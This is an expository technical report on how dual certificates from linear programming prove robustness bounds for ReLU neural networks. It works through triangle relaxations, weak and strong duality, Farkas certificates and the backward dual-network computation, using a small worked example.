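# Dual certificates for neural network verification: how weak duality turns a robustness claim into a checkable inequality

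## What is being verified, and where does the linear program come from?

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network satisfies a stated property on every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, so testing cannot cover it. A dual certificate is one kind of evidence for such a proof. It is a list of numbers, one weight for each constraint in a linear description of the network. Anyone can use these numbers to calculate an upper limit on the network's worst behaviour by plain arithmetic, without having to trust the person or program that found them. The idea comes from linear programming, the theory of maximising a linear function under linear inequalities. Networks are not linear, so a linear program must first be derived from the network, and this step loses some accuracy.

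### The property and the worst case

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Write $z^{(0)} = x$ for the input. Layer $i$ multiplies the values of the layer before it by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, and then each neuron replaces a negative result by zero:

$$s^{(i)} = W^{(i)} z^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}, \qquad z^{(i)} = \max(0, s^{(i)}).$$

The function $\max(0, s)$ is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A neuron outputs $s$ when $s$ is positive, in which case we call it on, and 0 when $s$ is negative, in which case we call it off. The last layer, layer $L$, has no ReLU, so the network's output is $f(x) = s^{(L)}$. Without the ReLUs, the network would reduce to multiplying by one matrix and adding one constant vector, and verifying it would be easy.

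A specification consists of a set $S$ of allowed inputs and a linear inequality that the outputs must satisfy for all of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked several on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One covers all situations in which an intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft carrying the network flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. In these situations, the network's score for the advisory "clear of conflict" must be at most 1500.

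The standard case is robustness to small changes in the input. Take an image $\hat{x}$ that a classifier labels correctly, and let $S$ contain every image that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate. The specification requires that a given wrong class never scores higher than the right one for any $x$ in $S$. This is the inequality $c^\top f(x) + d \le 0$, where $c$ has a 1 for the wrong class, a −1 for the right class and zeros elsewhere, and $d = 0$. A classifier with ten classes therefore needs nine such inequalities for each image, and a verifier can check them one at a time.

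Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, turn the specification into an optimisation problem by asking for its largest violation:

$$p^\star = \max_{x \in S} \; \left( c^\top f(x) + d \right).$$

The specification holds exactly when the worst-case objective $p^\star$ is at most 0. Papers differ on the sign convention. In this report, the worst case is always a maximum, so a useful bound is an upper bound. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, instead minimise the margin by which the correct class beats a rival, and look for a lower bound above zero. Multiplying by −1 converts one convention to the other, so a margin of at least 0.3 corresponds to a worst-case objective of at most −0.3.

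### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The quick way to study $p^\star$ is to attack the network by searching $S$ for an input with a high objective value, usually by following gradients. The objective value at each input tried is a lower bound on $p^\star$. If one of these values is above zero, that input is a counterexample and the robustness claim is false. If none is, the sign of $p^\star$ is still unknown, because the search may have missed a counterexample.

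Wong and Kolter ran two common attacks on the same conventionally trained classifier of handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, raised the error to 50.01%, while projected gradient descent, which takes many, raised it to 81.68%. Someone who ran only the single-step attack would have believed that the network classified about half the images correctly under attack, when the true figure was at most 18.32%.

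Failures can also be much harder to find than that. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes 26 networks trained to give wrong answers at 206 planted inputs while resisting attacks nearly everywhere else. The benchmark is meant to catch faulty verifiers, but it also shows that attacks can find nothing even when a violation is known to exist. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, samples inputs, refines the most extreme ones, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it has computed stay clear of a violation. The tool's own description, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, labels these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

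An upper bound on $p^\star$ can rule out violations. For example, if $p^\star \le -0.3$, then no input in $S$ violates the specification, including inputs that nobody has tested.

### Why not compute the worst case exactly?

Exact verification is possible in principle. Fixing each neuron as on or off turns its ReLU into a linear equation ($z = s$ or $z = 0$) together with a linear condition on $s$. The resulting problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. But $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$ on/off patterns, which is about $10^{90}$ for the 300 ReLUs in each ACAS Xu network. Good solvers skip nearly all of these patterns, but nobody knows a method that avoids exponential time in the worst case.

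Katz and colleagues argued that finding a violation is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Their reduction starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause contains at least one true literal out of three, where a literal is a variable or its negation. A single ReLU can evaluate a clause. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the values of its literals, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then $1 - \max(0, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$ equals 1 if any literal is true and 0 if all are false. The network's output is the sum of these values, so with every variable set to 0 or 1, it can equal the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies all of them.

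The idea behind the proof was right, but two steps had gaps. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) pointed out that real-valued inputs need not behave like bits, and that the proof did not limit how many digits a violating input might need. They repaired both steps and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, give a version that is easier to see through. Take a graph with a positive or negative weight $w_{ij}$ on each edge, and build the network

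$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij} \left( \max(0, x_i - x_j) + \max(0, x_j - x_i) \right) = \sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\, |x_i - x_j|.$$

If $x_i = 1$ for the nodes in one group and $x_i = 0$ for the rest, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Deciding whether the output can exceed zero therefore means deciding whether some division of the graph has positive weight, which is NP-complete. The hardness result holds for every threshold and every input set that contains an open region, so the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer and not from the shape of $S$. The problem also remains hard when the weights are small and sparse. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves hardness for one hidden layer in which each neuron has only a constant number of nonzero weights.

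Hardness also limits what certificates can prove. A violation has a short proof, which is the input that causes it. If every true specification also had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, the complexity classes NP and coNP would coincide, which few theorists expect. Any format of short, quickly checkable certificates, including dual certificates, will therefore probably miss some true specifications.

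People verify networks despite these difficulties. The 2026 competition had 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, and the networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. But the usual first step is to look for a close upper bound on $p^\star$ instead of computing it exactly.

### Interval bounds and a small example

The simplest upper bound comes from interval arithmetic. Suppose each value $z_j$ feeding a neuron lies between $\underline{z}_j$ and $\overline{z}_j$. The neuron's input $s = \sum_j w_j z_j + b$ is largest when every positive weight meets an upper limit and every negative weight a lower one:

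$$u = \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j \overline{z}_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j \underline{z}_j + b.$$

Swapping the roles of the limits gives a lower bound $l$. Together, $l$ and $u$ are the neuron's pre-activation bounds, meaning proved limits on $s$ before the ReLU is applied. The neuron's output then lies between $\max(0, l)$ and $\max(0, u)$, and the calculation repeats for the next layer.

Here is a network small enough to do by hand. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over $[-1, 1]$, and

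$$s_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad s_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad z_k = \max(0, s_k), \quad f = z_1 + z_2.$$

The true maximum of $f$ is 2. If both neurons are on, $f = 2x_1 \le 2$. If only one is on, $f$ is $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$, which is also at most 2, and if both are off, $f$ is 0. At the input $(1, 0)$, $f$ equals 2.

Interval arithmetic puts $s_1$ and $s_2$ in $[-2, 2]$, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie in $[0, 2]$ and $f \le 4$. This bound is correct but twice the true maximum. The two neurons cannot both reach 2, since $z_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$, while $z_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$. Interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that both neurons share the same $x_2$.

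The losses compound in deeper networks. Wong and Kolter took a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons and allowed changes of 0.05 to its two inputs. One output stayed between 1.81 and 1.85, but the layer-by-layer intervals placed it between −11.68 and 13.47, a range too wide to be useful for almost any specification.

### The triangle

Pre-activation bounds are still useful because they separate stable neurons from unstable ones. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is on for every allowed input and $z = s$. If $u \le 0$, it is always off and $z = 0$. In both cases the neuron is stable, and a linear equation describes it exactly. If $l < 0 < u$, the bounds allow both states, and the neuron is unstable.

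For an unstable neuron, draw $z$ against $s$. The graph of the ReLU between $l$ and $u$ is a bent line, running flat from $(l, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and then diagonally up to $(u, u)$. No set of linear inequalities can pick out a bent line, because with any two points such inequalities also admit the whole segment between them. The best they can do is describe the smallest convex region that contains the line, and that is the triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. Each side gives one inequality. The flat side gives $z \ge 0$ and the diagonal gives $z \ge s$. The long side joins $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$, so it rises by $u$ over a distance of $u - l$, and points on or below it satisfy

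$$z \le \frac{u\,(s - l)}{u - l}.$$

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives a short proof that these inequalities describe the convex hull exactly, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter given only $l$ and $u$. Tighter bounds do give a tighter relaxation. The triangle has area $-lu/2$, so halving both $l$ and $u$ cuts it to a quarter, and much of the practical work in verification goes into improving the pre-activation bounds.

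Ehlers (2017) introduced the relaxation in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Ehlers started from interval bounds and used the triangles inside a larger search, where a logic solver tried combinations of on/off states and the linear program ruled out infeasible combinations early. Wong and Kolter dropped the search and used the relaxation by itself. The same approach now applies well beyond ReLUs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, define a linear relaxation of any operation as a pair of linear functions, one below it and one above it over its whole input range. Their verifier, which won the 2026 competition, relaxes sines and other smooth functions this way.

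### The linear program

Put a triangle in place of every unstable ReLU, leave everything else as it was, and the worst-case problem becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & c^\top s^{(L)} + d \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \hat{x}_j - \varepsilon \le z^{(0)}_j \le \hat{x}_j + \varepsilon && \text{for every input coordinate } j, \\
& s^{(i)} = W^{(i)} z^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)} && \text{for every layer } i = 1, \dots, L, \\
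& z = s && \text{for every neuron with } l \ge 0, \\
& z = 0 && \text{for every neuron with } u \le 0, \\
& z \ge 0, \;\; z \ge s, \;\; z \le \tfrac{u(s-l)}{u-l} && \text{for every neuron with } l < 0 < u.
\end{aligned}
$$

The variables are the inputs and all the $s$ and $z$ values. The bounds $l$ and $u$ are computed beforehand, so they are constants and every constraint is linear.

The optimum of this program is at least $p^\star$. On any allowed input, the real network's internal values satisfy the layer equations, and each pair $(s, z)$ lies on the bent line and therefore inside its triangle, provided that $l$ and $u$ are valid. Every real computation, including the worst one, is thus a feasible point of the program. The program also admits points that no real computation produces, which can raise the maximum but not lower it.

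In the example both neurons have $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so the long side of the triangle is $z_k \le \tfrac{1}{2}s_k + 1$. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$f = z_1 + z_2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}(s_1 + s_2) + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

This time $x_2$ cancels, which it could not do in interval arithmetic. The linear program attains the value 3 at $x = (1, 0)$, with $s = (1, 1)$ and $z = (1.5, 1.5)$. At that input, the real network has $z = (1, 1)$ and output 2. The linear program's maximum is therefore 3, between the true maximum of 2 and the interval bound of 4.

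### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it decides every property given enough time. The linear program gives a method that is sound, at least in exact arithmetic, but incomplete. In the example, the linear program proves the specification $f \le 3.5$, which intervals cannot. The specification $f \le 2.5$ is also true, but the linear program's upper bound of 3 does not prove it. The point that attains this bound is not a counterexample either, because the network never produces it, so the verifier must return "unknown". The specification $f \le 1.5$ is false, so no valid upper bound can prove it.

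SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool entered in the competition, follows this plan. It first attacks the network, then computes upper bounds with a method related to the linear program that needs less computation, and answers "unknown" if neither step settles the question. The scoring favours such caution: a correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150. Reluplex and Ehlers's solver are complete because they go on to split unstable neurons into their on and off cases until every case is decided, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

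Even the incomplete method takes a lot of computation if it solves the linear program exactly. The program has variables for every neuron, and Wong and Kolter judged that solving it with standard software for each image and each wrong class was intractable. They did not need the optimum, because any upper bound on the program's value is also an upper bound on $p^\star$, and every feasible point of the program's dual gives such a bound.

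## Why does one dual feasible point prove a bound for every input?

The bound of 3 for the small network came from adding two triangle inequalities and then using $x_1 \le 1$. Duality theory generalizes this step by describing which ways of adding constraints give a valid bound. It also shows that for a linear program, no other kind of argument can give a better bound.

### Weak duality

Collect all the variables of the linear program (the inputs and every $s$ and $z$) into one vector $v$, and write each constraint as a row of $Av \le b$. An equation becomes two rows, one for each direction. The program is then

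$$\text{maximise } c^\top v \quad \text{subject to } Av \le b,$$

where $c$ now has an entry for every variable, and is zero except at the variables that make up the objective. A constant such as $d$ does not affect the maximisation, so we can add it to the bound afterwards.

Now give each constraint a weight $y_i$, called its multiplier. Suppose that no weight is negative and that the weighted rows add up to exactly the objective, so $y \ge 0$ and $y^\top A = c^\top$. Then every $v$ that satisfies the constraints also satisfies

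$$c^\top v = y^\top A v \le y^\top b.$$

That line is the whole proof of weak duality. The equality holds because the weighted rows add up to the objective. The inequality holds because multiplying each $a_i^\top v \le b_i$ by a non-negative number and adding the results preserves the direction of the inequality.

A vector $y$ that meets the two conditions is a dual feasible point. We choose $y$ without reference to any particular $v$, so one $y$ can cover infinitely many inputs. The values inside the network form a feasible $v$ for every input, and $y^\top b$ bounds the objective at each such $v$.

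Nemirovski (2024), in *Introduction to Linear Optimization*, arrives at the dual program by asking for the best bound of this kind:

$$\text{minimise } y^\top b \quad \text{subject to } y \ge 0, \; y^\top A = c^\top.$$

This is also a linear program, with the weights as its variables. Nemirovski keeps each equation as one constraint instead of two and lets its weight have either sign, since an equation stays true when multiplied by a negative number. The example below does the same.

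### Three tests

Suppose someone hands over a vector $y$ as evidence that $c^\top v \le \tau$ throughout the relaxation. The recipient has three things to check:

1. **Signs.** No inequality has a negative weight.
2. **Equality.** For each variable, the weighted coefficients add up to that variable's coefficient in the objective, so $y^\top A = c^\top$.
3. **Value.** The weighted right-hand sides add up to at most $\tau$, so $y^\top b \le \tau$.

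A dual certificate for the claim is a vector that passes all three checks. Gokavarapu, whose proof-carrying scheme is theoretical, calls it an entailment certificate, and calls it a dual bound certificate in a companion preprint, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025).

The equality test takes one multiplication and one addition for each nonzero entry of $A$, and the other two take a step or so per constraint. The total cost is therefore linear in the number of nonzeros. In a network's linear program, most of the nonzeros are the network's own weights, which enter through the layer equations. Checking a certificate thus takes roughly as many operations as running the network on one input, however long the search for $y$ took. (The operations are more expensive if the checker uses exact fractions.)

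### The certificate for the example

The linear program for the small network has twelve constraints: four for the input box, two equations defining $s_1$ and $s_2$, and three for each of the two triangles. The certificate gives nonzero weights to five of them. Each row of the table shows a constraint's coefficients multiplied by its weight, with all variables on the left-hand side.

| Constraint | Weight | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Right-hand side |
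|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 \le \tfrac12 s_1 + 1$ | 1 | | | −½ | | 1 | | 1 |
| $z_2 \le \tfrac12 s_2 + 1$ | 1 | | | | −½ | | 1 | 1 |
| $s_1 = x_1 + x_2$ | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ | | | | 0 |
| $s_2 = x_1 - x_2$ | ½ | −½ | ½ | | ½ | | | 0 |
| $x_1 \le 1$ | 1 | 1 | | | | | | 1 |
| **Sum** | | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **1** | **1** | **3** |

The bottom row is $z_1 + z_2 \le 3$. The signs are right and the left side is the objective $f = z_1 + z_2$, so $f \le 3$. The certificate therefore proves the specification $f \le 3.5$, which the interval bound of 4 could not prove.

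Other weights also work. For example, we can keep the five above and put an extra weight $t \ge 0$ on both $x_2 \le 1$ and $-x_2 \le 1$. The two new $x_2$ terms cancel, so the equality test still passes, and the value rises to $3 + 2t$. At $t = \tfrac12$ the value is 4, the same as the interval bound, which is looser because it misses the cancellation of $x_2$.

The last section showed that every real computation is a feasible point of the linear program. Combined with weak duality, this gives a chain that holds for every dual feasible $y$:

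$$\underbrace{p^\star}_{\text{true worst case}} \;\le\; \underbrace{p_{\mathrm{LP}}}_{\text{optimum of the linear program}} \;\le\; \underbrace{y^\top b}_{\text{value of the dual point}}.$$

In the example, the chain is $2 \le 3 \le 3 + 2t$. Better weights can close the gap on the right but not the one on the left, which comes from the triangles. Relaxing the network first is not necessary, because weak duality also holds for non-convex problems (Boyd and Vandenberghe, *Convex Optimization*). A later section applies multipliers directly to the ReLU equations.

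### From a bound to a contradiction

Many solvers look for a contradiction instead of a bound. They add the violation to the constraints and try to show that the resulting system has no solution. Negative statements like this are often hard to prove. Nemirovski's analogy is that a person can show they know French by speaking it, but has no similar way to show that they don't.

A Farkas certificate proves that a system of linear inequalities $Av \le b$ has no solution. It is a vector $y \ge 0$ with $y^\top A = 0$ and $y^\top b < 0$. If some $v$ satisfied every constraint, weighting the constraints by $y$ and adding them would give $0 \le y^\top b$, which contradicts $y^\top b < 0$. A checker runs the same three tests as before, with the objective set to zero and the value required to be strictly negative.

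To convert the example, add the constraint $f \ge 3.5$, written as $-z_1 - z_2 \le -3.5$, and give it weight 1. The five weighted constraints above add up to $z_1 + z_2 \le 3$, so including the new one gives

$$0 \le 3 - 3.5 = -0.5.$$

A violation of $f \le 3.5$ means $f > 3.5$. Every such case also satisfies $f \ge 3.5$, so ruling out $f \ge 3.5$ is enough.

A Farkas certificate for the relaxation together with the violation can also be converted back into a dual certificate for the bound. Let $\mu$ be its weight on the violation. If $\mu$ were zero, the remaining constraints would contradict each other, but every run of the real network satisfies them. So $\mu$ is nonzero, and dividing all the other weights by $\mu$ gives the dual certificate.

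Unlike a dual certificate, a Farkas certificate can be rescaled freely. Doubling all the weights in the example clears the fractions and gives $0 \le -1$. If we double the weights in a dual certificate, the sum becomes $2f \le 6$ and the certificate fails the equality test. Gokavarapu therefore rescales the target inequality along with the weights.

A worked example in the same paper shows why the equality test is needed. Two neurons satisfy $z_i \le \tfrac14 x_i$ with $x_i \le 1$, and the aim is to rule out $z_1 + z_2 \ge \tfrac{7}{12}$. The printed certificate puts weight 1 on the two neuron constraints and on the violation, and weight 0 on $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$. Its value of $-\tfrac{7}{12}$ looks like a contradiction only because the paper's calculation drops the $x$ terms. The weighted sum is actually $-\tfrac14 x_1 - \tfrac14 x_2 \le -\tfrac{7}{12}$, which $x = (2, 2)$ satisfies,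 and the paper's own checker would have rejected the certificate. Adding weight $\tfrac14$ on each of the two input constraints cancels the $x$ terms and changes the value to $-\tfrac{1}{12}$, which proves the original claim.

### Stopping early

A solver that stops before it reaches the best weights still gives a valid bound. At $t = 0.2$ the value is 3.4, which is worse than 3 but still proves the specification $f \le 3.5$. At $t = 1$ the value is 5, which proves $f \le 5$ but not the specification.

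Stopping early on the original maximisation does not give an upper bound on $p^\star$. Suppose the solver stops at the feasible point $x = (1, 0)$, $s = (1, 1)$, $z = (1.4, 1.4)$, where the objective is 2.8. This does not show that the network can reach 2.8, since the network outputs 2 at that input. It also does not show that the network stays below 2.8, because other feasible points of the relaxation have higher values. The value 2.8 is only a lower bound on $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$, and since $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$ lies above $p^\star$, $p^\star$ could be higher or lower than 2.8. Running the network on $x$ would give a lower bound on $p^\star$, but this amounts to an attack that takes its input from the relaxation.

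Feasible points of the relaxation do help in judging the weights. For any feasible $v$ and dual feasible $y$,

$$y^\top b - c^\top v = \sum_i y_i \left( b_i - a_i^\top v \right),$$

and no term on the right is negative. If every term is zero, the bound equals the objective at $v$, so both are optimal. At $x = (1, 0)$, $s = (1, 1)$, $z = (1.5, 1.5)$, all five constraints in the table hold with equality, so 3 is the exact optimum of the linear program. The constraints $x_2 \le 1$ and $-x_2 \le 1$ each have a slack of 1 at this point, which accounts for the $2t$ that the extra weights add. The same point shows that the search for weights proving $f \le 2.5$ is hopeless, even though the specification is true.

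Systems that use these bounds are one-sided in the same way. Wong and Kolter describe their method as guaranteed to detect every adversarial example within the allowed perturbation, though it may also flag some harmless inputs. Suppose an attacker changes an image $x$ into $x'$ by at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel, and this changes the predicted class. A certificate around $x'$ would prove that all images within $\varepsilon$ of $x'$ get the same class as $x'$. But $x$ is within that distance and gets a different class, so no such certificate can exist, and a system that flags every uncertified input will flag $x'$. It will also flag an unaltered image whenever the bound is too loose to certify it.

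### Does a certificate always exist?

Weak duality shows that a certificate is enough to prove a bound. Within the relaxation, Farkas's lemma guarantees that a certificate exists whenever $Av \le b$ has no solution. *Separation as a proof system* (Farina, 2025) gives a short geometric proof of the lemma.

Consider the set $K$ of all right-hand sides for which the system does have a solution. Adding two members of $K$, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another member, so $K$ is a convex cone. It is also closed. If $b$ lies outside $K$, then some plane through the origin separates the two, which means that there is a vector $u$ with $u^\top b < 0$ and $u^\top k \ge 0$ for every $k$ in $K$. Two choices of $k$ are enough to identify $u$:

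- For any $v$, the vector $Av$ is in $K$, and so is $-Av$. Hence $u^\top A v$ is both at least 0 and at most 0 for every $v$, which forces $u^\top A = 0$.
- The vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere is in $K$, because $v = 0$ solves the system with that right-hand side. Hence $u_i \ge 0$.

So $u$ passes all three tests for a Farkas certificate.

Suppose that $c^\top v \le \tau$ holds at every feasible point of the relaxation. Then no point satisfies both the constraints and $c^\top v > \tau$. Nemirovski proves a version of the lemma that allows strict inequalities, so weights that give a contradiction exist in this case too, and dividing them by the weight on $c^\top v > \tau$ gives a dual certificate. When $\tau$ is the optimum of the linear program, the certificate's value must equal $\tau$, since weak duality rules out anything smaller. This is strong duality, which states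 that if a linear program has a finite maximum, the dual program has a minimum equal to it.

Strong duality guarantees that if a set of linear constraints implies a linear inequality, a single weighted sum of those constraints proves it, even if the original derivation took many nonlinear steps. For example, Nemirovski deduces $p + q \le 2$ from $-1 \le p \le 1$ and $-1 \le q \le 1$ by squaring both variables and applying the Cauchy inequality, but adding $p \le 1$ and $q \le 1$ gives the same bound.

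In Nemirovski's terms, a certification scheme is complete if everything that has the property has a certificate. Dual certificates are complete for the relaxation but not for the network, where $f \le 2.5$ holds but has no dual certificate.

Farina explains that a solution is a short certificate that a linear system is feasible, and Farkas multipliers are a short certificate that it is not. For exact verification, short certificates are known only for violations.

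### Rational weights, and not too many of them

An exact checker needs weights it can represent as fractions. If $A$, $b$ and $c$ are rational, an optimal $y$ can be chosen to be rational too. Gokavarapu derives this from the fact that the dual program attains its minimum at a vertex, where the nonzero weights solve a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. Solving such a system takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so the solution is also rational. The data are rational in practice, because every finite floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two, and the triangle slopes $u/(u-l)$ are ratios of such numbers.

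If the linear program has $N$ variables, some optimal certificate also has at most $N$ nonzero weights. Suppose a certificate $y$ has more. Each constraint's coefficients form a vector of length $N$, and any $N + 1$ such vectors are linearly dependent, so some combination $\delta$ of the constraints in use cancels every variable. Adding a multiple of $\delta$ to $y$ therefore does not affect the equality test. We can move $y$ along $\delta$, in a direction that does not raise the value, until some weight reaches zero. That constraint drops out, and we repeat until at most $N$ remain. The value cannot keep falling without a weight reaching zero, because the direction would then be a Farkas certificate that the relaxation is infeasible, and the relaxation has solutions.

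The wasteful certificates with $t > 0$, for example, use seven constraints, while the program has six variables. The constraints $x_2 \le 1$ and $-x_2 \le 1$ add up to $0 \le 2$, so lowering both weights together reduces the value until both constraints drop out, leaving the five in the table. For Farkas certificates, Gokavarapu proves a limit of $N + 1$ constraints, where the extra one accounts for the violation.

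In the basic relaxation, this limit removes only about half of the constraints, because each unstable neuron adds two variables and four constraints (its equation and three sides of a triangle). An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs would still need up to about 600 weights for one bound. The limit is more useful when a verifier adds many constraints to tighten the relaxation, because $N$ stays the same.

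### What the bound depends on

A certificate proves an inequality from a list of constraints, so the list has to be right. The pre-activation bounds are the easiest to overlook. Suppose someone wrongly enters $l = -\tfrac12$ and $u = \tfrac12$ for both neurons in the example, instead of $-2$ and $2$. The long side of each triangle becomes $z_k \le \tfrac12 s_k + \tfrac14$, and the weights from the table still pass the sign and equality tests. The value is now $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + 1 = 1.5$, which appears to prove $f \le 1.5$, although the network outputs 2 at $(1, 0)$.

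The bounds therefore need proofs too, and dual certificates can provide them. Adding $s_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$, each with weight 1, proves $s_1 \le 2$. Gokavarapu uses the same method to certify that a neuron is always off. If $s = -2x - \tfrac15$ and $0 \le x \le 1$, then weight 2 on $-x \le 0$ and weight 1 on the definition of $s$ give $s \le -\tfrac15$, so the verifier may replace the ReLU by $z = 0$. In a deep network, the bounds for each layer rely on triangles from the layers before it. A full proof is then a sequence of certificates, with up to two for each neuron, followed by one for the specification.

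The input set is also part of the list. The same weights remain dual feasible if the box shrinks, because the sign and equality tests do not involve $b$. With inputs in $[-0.8, 0.8]$, the old pre-activation bounds are still valid, and the table proves $f \le 2.8$ without a new search. Enlarging the box can invalidate the proof, because $s_1$ could then exceed 2 and the triangles would no longer contain the ReLU's graph.

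All of this applies to the network as a formula over the real numbers. A deployed network rounds at every step, and so does a solver that computes the weights. Both kinds of rounding need separate treatment.

Checking a certificate cannot show that the specification was the right one to prove. One specification in Dvijotham and colleagues' paper is meant to capture monotonicity, the property that raising any input never lowers the output. It fixes one input $\hat{x}$ and requires that every input at least as large in each coordinate gives an output at least as large. A certificate proves this only for that $\hat{x}$, but monotonicity requires it for every $\hat{x}$. Likewise, a certificate that an image classifier tolerates changes of up to 0.1 per pixel does not usually cover a rotated image, because rotation usually changes some pixels by far more than that. For the collision avoidance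 network, a certificate could show that the score for "clear of conflict" stays at or below 1500 when the intruder is distant, but the system's designers have to judge whether 1500 is the right threshold.

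## How can one backward pass produce a dual feasible point?

Every dual feasible point gives a bound, but finding one means choosing weights that satisfy the equality test for thousands of variables. For a general linear program, this takes a solver. A network's linear program is easier because it is layered, so each variable appears only in the constraints of its own neuron and in the equations of the next layer. If we fix the weights at the output and work back towards the input, each new equation has only a few unknowns left, and we can solve it directly. Wong and Kolter noticed that this calculation, which they called the dual network, is almost the same as backpropagation, the backward pass that computes a network's gradients during training.

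### A weight for every constraint

Take an unstable neuron with input $s$ and output $z$, and write $k = u/(u-l)$ for the slope of the long side of its triangle, which lies between 0 and 1. With all variables on the left-hand side, the constraints and their weights are:

| Constraint | Weight | Sign of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| $s^{(i)} - W^{(i)} z^{(i-1)} = b^{(i)}$ | $\nu^{(i)}$ | any |
| $z - ks \le -kl$ (long side) | $\lambda$ | $\ge 0$ |
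| $-z \le 0$ (flat side) | $\mu$ | $\ge 0$ |
| $s - z \le 0$ (diagonal side) | $\tau$ | $\ge 0$ |
| $z^{(0)}_j \le \hat{x}_j + \varepsilon$ | $\xi^+_j$ | $\ge 0$ |
| $-z^{(0)}_j \le -\hat{x}_j + \varepsilon$ | $\xi^-_j$ | $\ge 0$ |

The vector $\nu^{(i)}$ has one entry for each neuron in layer $i$, and every unstable neuron has its own $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\tau$. For a stable neuron, a single equation, $z = s$ or $z = 0$, replaces the triangle, and the weight on that equation can have either sign.

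The equality test now gives one condition per variable. The objective is $c^\top s^{(L)}$, and the outputs $s^{(L)}$ appear in no constraint except their own equation, so

$$\nu^{(L)} = c.$$

The output $z$ of a hidden neuron appears in its own triangle and in every equation of the next layer. Write

$$\hat{\nu}^{(i)} = (W^{(i+1)})^\top \nu^{(i+1)}$$

for the combined weight that the next layer's equations put on the outputs of layer $i$. The hidden variables do not appear in the objective, so their coefficients must add up to zero. For the $z$ and the $s$ of an unstable neuron, this means

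$$\lambda - \mu - \tau = \hat{\nu}, \qquad \nu = k\lambda - \tau.$$

For input coordinate $j$, the condition is $\xi^+_j - \xi^-_j = \hat{\nu}^{(0)}_j$.

### Working back from the output

Suppose we already have $\nu^{(i+1)}$. Multiplying it by the transposed weight matrix gives $\hat{\nu}^{(i)}$. For each unstable neuron, we need non-negative $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\tau$ that satisfy the first equation. The second equation then gives $\nu$.

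If $\hat{\nu} \ge 0$, a larger $z$ raises the objective, so the proof needs an upper limit on $z$. The triangle's only upper limit is its long side, so we set $\lambda = \hat{\nu}$ and $\mu = \tau = 0$, which gives $\nu = k\hat{\nu}$.

If $\hat{\nu} < 0$, a smaller $z$ raises the objective, so we need a lower limit on $z$. The triangle has two, $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge s$, and we can divide the weight $|\hat{\nu}|$ between them. If we put a share $\alpha$ on $z \ge s$ and the rest on $z \ge 0$, we get $\tau = \alpha|\hat{\nu}|$, $\mu = (1-\alpha)|\hat{\nu}|$ and $\lambda = 0$, so $\nu = \alpha\hat{\nu}$. Here $\alpha$ is the neuron's slope parameter, and any value in $[0, 1]$ keeps both weights non-negative.

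For a neuron that is always on, the equation $z = s$ passes the weight through unchanged. For one that is always off, $s$ appears in no constraint except its own layer equation, so $\nu$ must be zero. The complete rule is

$$\nu_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if neuron } j \text{ is always off,} \\ \hat{\nu}_j & \text{if it is always on,} \\ k_j\,\hat{\nu}_j & \text{if it is unstable and } \hat{\nu}_j \ge 0, \\ \alpha_j\,\hat{\nu}_j & \text{if it is unstable and } \hat{\nu}_j < 0. \end{cases}$$

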